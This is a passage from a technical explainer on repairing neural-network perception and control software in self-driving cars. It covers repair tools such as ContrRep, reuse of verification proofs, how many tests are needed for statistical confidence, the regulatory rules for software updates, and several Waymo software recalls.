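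ContrRep repairs a network without retraining it. Like Arachne, it uses differential evolution to search for new values for suspect weights, but it scores each candidate by the share of simulated tests that the whole system passes. Lyu and colleagues damaged ten weights in each of four working controllers and gave ContrRep the list of damaged weights, sometimes with two or four undamaged ones added. The share of tests passed rose from 20% to between 81% and 92% for one cruise controller, and from 24% to between 73% and 81% for the other. The repaired controllers still passed almost all of the tests that the damaged ones had passed.

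Fuel control was harder to repair. In one set of repairs, ContrRep fixed 32% of the failing tests but broke 35% of the passing ones. This can happen because ContrRep scores a repair only by the total number of tests that pass.

These controllers had at most 1,800 weights, and the location of the damage was known. A driving network with learned errors offers neither advantage. Simulation also takes a lot of computation, since one repair needed at least 250,000 test runs. A faster version avoided 43% to 84% of these runs by ordering the tests by their margin. If a candidate failed to fix an easy test, the tool skipped the harder ones on the assumption that it would fail those too. The faster version usually repaired somewhat less. Even with fewer runs, a camera network would need a realistic image for every moment of every run.

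### Why fewer perception errors may not prevent crashes

The controllers in these experiments received exact measurements, so the studies did not test how a repaired camera network affects driving. Better scores for such a network do not guarantee safer driving, partly because the timing of errors matters. Suppose a camera records a pedestrian in 100 frames over ten seconds. Before the repair, the detector misses the pedestrian in 20 separate frames, and the tracking software fills in every gap. After the repair, it misses only ten frames, but they are consecutive. The error rate has halved, but the car now fails to detect the pedestrian for a full second, during which it travels 14 metres at 50 km/h.

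The reverse can also happen. If a detector draws a perfect box and the software then enlarges its width and height by a factor of 1.5, the IoU falls from 1 to 0.44. A standard test, with its usual threshold of 0.5, would count this as an error, although the larger box makes the car keep a greater distance.

The rest of the driving software may also depend on the old detector's behavior. Suppose the developers found that the detector often reported pedestrians who were not there, so they set the car to brake only after five consecutive detections. Even if a repair removed most of the false reports, the car would still wait for five detections before braking for a real pedestrian until the developers changed that setting.

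Recorded images cannot show all of these effects, because the camera took them while the old software was driving. If the repaired network makes the car brake earlier or steer differently, the next frames change too, and the car may reach situations that are missing from the recording. For example, a controller retrained by AutoRepair followed the car ahead at a new distance, which could lead to such situations.

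## What must be shown before a repaired network goes back on the road?

Repairing a network changes the function it computes, so engineers cannot assume that earlier test results and proofs still hold. They can reuse the labelled images, simulated scenes and hazard analysis, but they have to run the tests again, however small the patch, because changing a single weight can alter the network's output on inputs the repair was not meant to affect.

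Comparing the repaired network with the old one can reduce the testing needed. If the old network fails on a share $e$ of inputs, and the two networks give different labels on a share $d$, the new one fails on at most $e + d$. Engineers can measure $d$ on unlabelled recordings, and people only have to check the images on which the networks disagree. For example, if the old network is wrong on 0.5% of images and the two disagree on 0.2%, the new one is wrong on at most 0.7%. If half of the disagreements are corrections and half are new errors, its error rate is still 0.5%. The comparison relies on the old test result, which must still represent the roads where the car drives.

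### Reusing an old proof

Proofs can carry over in a similar way. Cheng and Yan (2020), in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, start from a network that a verifier has already proved safe. Cheng worked at the car supplier DENSO. The old proof stores a set $S_i$ for each layer, which contains every value the layer can produce for the permitted inputs. The last set lies within the safe outputs. If $g'_{i+1}$ is a layer after fine-tuning, the old proof still holds when

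$$g'_{i+1}(x) \in S_{i+1} \quad\text{for all } x \in S_i$$

at every layer, with the permitted inputs as the starting set and the safe outputs as the final one. Each check involves a single layer, so computers can run all of them at the same time.

One of the paper's examples has two inputs between −1 and 1 and computes

$$n_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - 2x_2), \quad n_2 = \text{ReLU}(-2x_1 + x_2), \quad n_3 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2),$$

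$$n_4 = \text{ReLU}(2n_1 + 2n_2 - n_3).$$

$n_1$ and $n_2$ can each reach 3, so the old proof stores the range 0 to 12 for $n_4$. Suppose fine-tuning raises the weight of $n_2$ from 2 to 2.5. Checking only the last layer then gives a maximum of 2 × 3 + 2.5 × 3 = 13.5, which is outside the stored range. But no input makes $n_1$ and $n_2$ reach 3 together. An exact calculation over both layers gives a maximum of 7.5, so the rest of the old proof still applies. This is why Cheng and Yan allow checks that span several layers.

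The failures that prompted a repair may also involve inputs that the old proof did not cover. In the same example with its original weights, letting the inputs rise to 1.1 raises the rough bound on $n_4$ to 12.4, but the true maximum is only 6.2, so the proof extends to the larger range. If a check fails, engineers can compute a larger set for that layer and see whether a later stored set still contains the result. In the worst case, they have to verify the whole network again.

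Cheng and Yan tried this on a one-tenth-scale car that followed a lane on a track. Its network took 224-by-224-pixel images and produced a single number, the position of the next point to steer towards. For four successive fine-tuned versions, the new check took 38%, 4%, 5% and 9% of the time the original proof took, assuming the separate checks run in parallel. The first reduction was the smallest because the original proof was already quick.

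The proofs covered only the layers after the convolutions, because verification tools could not handle the complete network. The researchers kept the convolutional weights fixed during fine-tuning, so the same image still produced the same inputs to the verified layers. The most effective repair methods retrain the whole network, which would remove this basis for reusing the proofs. A patch to the last layer, such as Arachne's, suits proof reuse much better, because every stored set before that layer remains valid and only the final check must be repeated.

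Later methods reuse more than these sets. Many verifiers split a proof into cases by which neurons are on or off, and the cases form a tree. The method in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) modifies the old network's tree to favour the splits that helped most, then starts the new proof from that tree. Both networks must have the same architecture, so the method cannot verify repairs that add a patch network, such as those made by REASSURE.

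*Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) presents a procedure well suited to repair. If the old network had a counterexample, the verifier first searches the same case for another one in the repaired network, and rechecks the cases it had proved safe only if it finds none. Large changes to the weights leave little of the earlier verification to reuse. *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (2021) describes how to prove safety in advance for a range of values around each weight, so that any repair within these ranges needs no new proof. Wider ranges allow larger repairs but make the estimate of possible outputs less precise, so the proof may fail.

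### How many tests are enough?

For a requirement that nobody can write as a formula, such as recognising pedestrians, engineers have to rely on samples. Suppose a network fails with probability $p$ on each of $n$ independent trials. The chance that it passes all of them is $(1-p)^n$. To rule out a failure rate of $p$ or higher with 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 5%:

$$(1-p)^n \leq 0.05, \quad\text{which gives}\quad n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

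For $p = 0.001$ the result is 2,995. About 3,000 trials without a failure are therefore evidence that the failure rate is at most 0.1%, because a network with a higher rate would pass the test less than one time in twenty. If even one trial fails, considerably more trials are needed to support the same limit.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failure | Trials needed with one failure |
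|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 470 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,000 |

The trials must be independent, but successive camera frames are not. If 3,000 frames show only 30 pedestrians, each in 100 frames, it is safer to count 30 trials. Even if all 30 succeed, the upper bound on the failure rate is still about 9.5%.

Rare scenes take much more driving to collect. If e-scooter riders are 1% of the people a car meets, collecting 3,000 of them from ordinary driving takes about 300,000 encounters. If only a tenth of those riders are out at night, collecting 3,000 night-time riders takes about 3 million encounters. Engineers can stage such scenes instead, but the sample then reflects the situations they thought of.

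Each misperception type with its own limit also needs its own evidence. The eAI project's prototype benchmark had 12 types. If every type has a limit of 0.1% and a 5% chance of passing wrongly, the chance that at least one passes wrongly could be as high as 60%. To keep the combined chance at 5%, each type's chance must be at most 5%/12, or about 0.4%. That requires about 5,500 trials per type, or 66,000 in total. The total is lower where types can share images. The same picture of a pedestrian, for example, can be used to test whether the network misses the person and whether it reports a rider.

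Testing on this scale cannot confirm the failure rates that carmakers set for whole functions. The lane-keeping example by Shahbeigi and colleagues allowed $4.7 \times 10^{-9}$ perception failures per hour. Confirming that rate would take about 640 million hours of driving without a failure. In October 2025, the robotaxi company Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week. At an assumed average of 30 miles per hour, that fleet would need more than 180 years to drive those hours, and it would have to start again after every software change.

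### Why used test images no longer count

The 3,000 trials cannot include images that guided the repair, because the network has already adapted to them. Images used only to choose between finished patches also give biased evidence. Suppose engineers try 20 patches that each fail on 0.1% of inputs, and keep one that passes all 3,000 test images. Each patch has a 5% chance of passing. If the results were independent, at least one would pass with probability $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. Patches for the same network tend to fail on the same images, so the real figure would be lower, but still above 5%.

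The final test therefore needs images that nobody has used to train the network, localise faults, search for repairs or choose settings. If engineers then repair the network's failures on these images, the set becomes development data, and the next version needs another 3,000 trials on new images. The old images can still reveal regressions, because a new error on one of them is a real error.

### What the rules ask when the software changes

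UN Regulation 156 covers software updates in the countries that apply it. Manufacturers must run an approved system for managing updates and assess whether an update affects functions that an authority has approved. If it does, they must involve the authority again. The European Commission (2025) listed the regulation among those due for amendment. The safety measures in ISO/PAS 8800 also apply after release. Neither the regulation nor ISO/PAS 8800 prescribes how many test images a repaired network must pass.

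A UN forum approved separate rules for self-driving cars on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers will need a safety management system and a safety case. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a parallel proposal for a global technical regulation, which adds validation in simulation, on test tracks and on real roads, as well as monitoring after release.

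The rules for approving vehicles were not yet in force in late 2026. In a notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave member countries six months to object, and the regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them do. Regulators have also not settled how large a software change should trigger a new assessment. The working group's topic lists, reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs, still included "System updates and thresholds" in May 2026. That threshold could determine whether an authority examines a repaired network's patch at all.

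The United States relies on intervention after release. NHTSA told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that it does not approve new vehicle technology in advance and that manufacturers themselves certify that their vehicles meet the safety standards (*Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?*, 2025). If a manufacturer finds a safety defect, it files a recall report describing the defect and the remedy. For driving software, the remedy is usually an over-the-air update, often released before the report is filed. NHTSA can later open a recall query to check whether the remedy worked.

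### What five recalls show about practice

Waymo's recalls are the best public record of what happens when a company repairs driving software that is already in use. Most of the faults were at least partly outside perception.

| Fault | Vehicles | Perception at fault? | Remedy | Recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting gates and chains | 1,212 | Possibly | Software update | Unclear |
| Passing stopped school buses | 3,067 | No, prediction of other vehicles' behaviour | Software update | Incidents continued, under investigation |
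| Entering flooded roads | 3,791 | No, the car detected the water | Restricted operation, final remedy pending in May 2026 | Unclear |
| Entering freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Partly | Freeway restrictions, then a software update | Similar incidents by November 2026 |
| Entering closed freeway lanes | 4,488 or 3,871 | Unclear | Freeway ban, final remedy pending in November 2026 | Too early to know |

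The school-bus fault was a regression. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces it to a software release of 20 August 2025 that changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. The cars already had a feature to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, this feature could classify a car waiting behind a school bus as being in the way, and the car would drive on. The feature had worked until the software around it changed, and replacing only the perception network carries the same risk.

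Waymo decided on 30 October to release a fix outside its normal schedule. The first cars received it on 5 November after "successful validation", and the whole fleet had it by 17 November. But CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software* reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, reported another violation after Waymo had announced the fix. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles in November 2026 because most of the known incidents had happened after the fix. Waymo replied that it had improved the cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March 2026.

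At least one later incident had a different cause from the autumn failures, so a test set built from those failures would probably not have exposed the problem. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US accident investigators, describes a car that stopped for a school bus in Austin on 12 January. The car asked a remote worker whether the bus had its signals on, and drove past after the worker wrongly answered "No".

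The freeway recall involves perception more directly. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), six cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix in April 2026. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had mitigations in place. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction because they prioritised avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, began updating the software on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June. The update improved recognition of construction zones, changed the cars' priorities and made them slow down when they might be in a construction zone.

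By November, cars were entering closed lanes again. California's motor vehicle department barred Waymo from the state's freeways after three cars drove into construction zones near Burlingame, according to The Machine Record's public register of robot incidents (*Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*). Days later Waymo recalled its cars for entering closed freeway lanes and for their behaviour at intersections where a person directs traffic. *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) counts 11 entries into closed lanes. Hale's total for the recall is 4,488 vehicles, but The Machine Record cites a report of 3,871, the same number as in the June recall. Nobody has established publicly whether the June remedy failed or the new incidents had another cause.

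These recalls reveal almost nothing about repair methods. In Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), on collisions with gates and chains, the company attributes the collisions to how the system detected the barriers or how it responded. Its full description of how the new software differs from the old is "The remedy includes a new software update." The later reports describe the changed behaviour, but all leave the field for the cause of the defect empty. None of the reports discloses whether engineers retrained a network, adjusted weights or rewrote ordinary code, or how many trials the remedy passed. The recalls show that software fixes can leave a hazard unresolved, but they provide no basis for comparing repair methods.

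### When repair cannot be shown to suffice

The quickest alternative is to narrow the operational design domain. When a Waymo car drove into a flooded section of road on 20 April 2026, the company restricted its service the same day through weather controls and map changes, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). In its reply, NHTSA treated this as an interim remedy and asked Waymo to describe the final one. This restriction requires no new weights and removes the need to test a repaired network on thousands of flooded roads.

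A driving restriction works only if someone can tell in advance where the danger will occur. Weather warnings and planned road closures make this possible, but a lane that workers closed ten minutes ago may not be on any map. The restriction then has to be broad, such as a ban on all freeways, and it may send cars through streets with more pedestrians. For school buses, a restriction by time of day would have been workable. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, asked Waymo whether it had stopped driving during the hours the Austin schools had requested.

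A runtime monitor checks the network while the car drives and raises an alarm when the network's output may be unreliable. Cheng and Yan used one that recorded the range of neuron values on known images and flagged any image whose values fell outside it. Such a monitor can catch unfamiliar scenes, but it would miss a pedestrian mislabeled as a rider if the neuron values stayed within the recorded range. If a repair changes the earlier layers, engineers have to record the ranges again.

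Using a monitor may reduce the testing needed only slightly. Suppose a network fails on 1% of trials and a monitor has to catch 90% of these failures, so that failures go unnoticed on only 0.1% of trials. To show the 90% catch rate with 95% confidence, the monitor has to catch 29 new failures without missing one. At a failure rate of 1%, collecting 29 failures takes about 2,900 trials, nearly as many as testing directly for a 0.1% failure rate. The car must also respond safely to an alarm. In the Austin incident, the car stopped and requested help, but the human's answer caused the violation.

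A second sensor can help if it fails in different situations. If a camera and a laser scanner each miss 1% of pedestrians independently, both miss 0.01% of pedestrians. But if the scanner misses 20% of the pedestrians that the camera misses, perhaps because a parked van hides them from both, both miss 0.2%, which is 20 times as many. Engineers therefore have to test the sensors together, and 300 successful trials of each one separately would not be enough.

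Additional sensors also do not correct a wrong decision, as in the flood, where the car had detected the water but drove on. They help more when the camera network confuses pedestrians with riders, because a laser scanner can still confirm that something is in the car's path. If the planning software brakes for any such obstacle, whatever its label, that confusion no longer stops the car from braking, though the car will make some needless stops.
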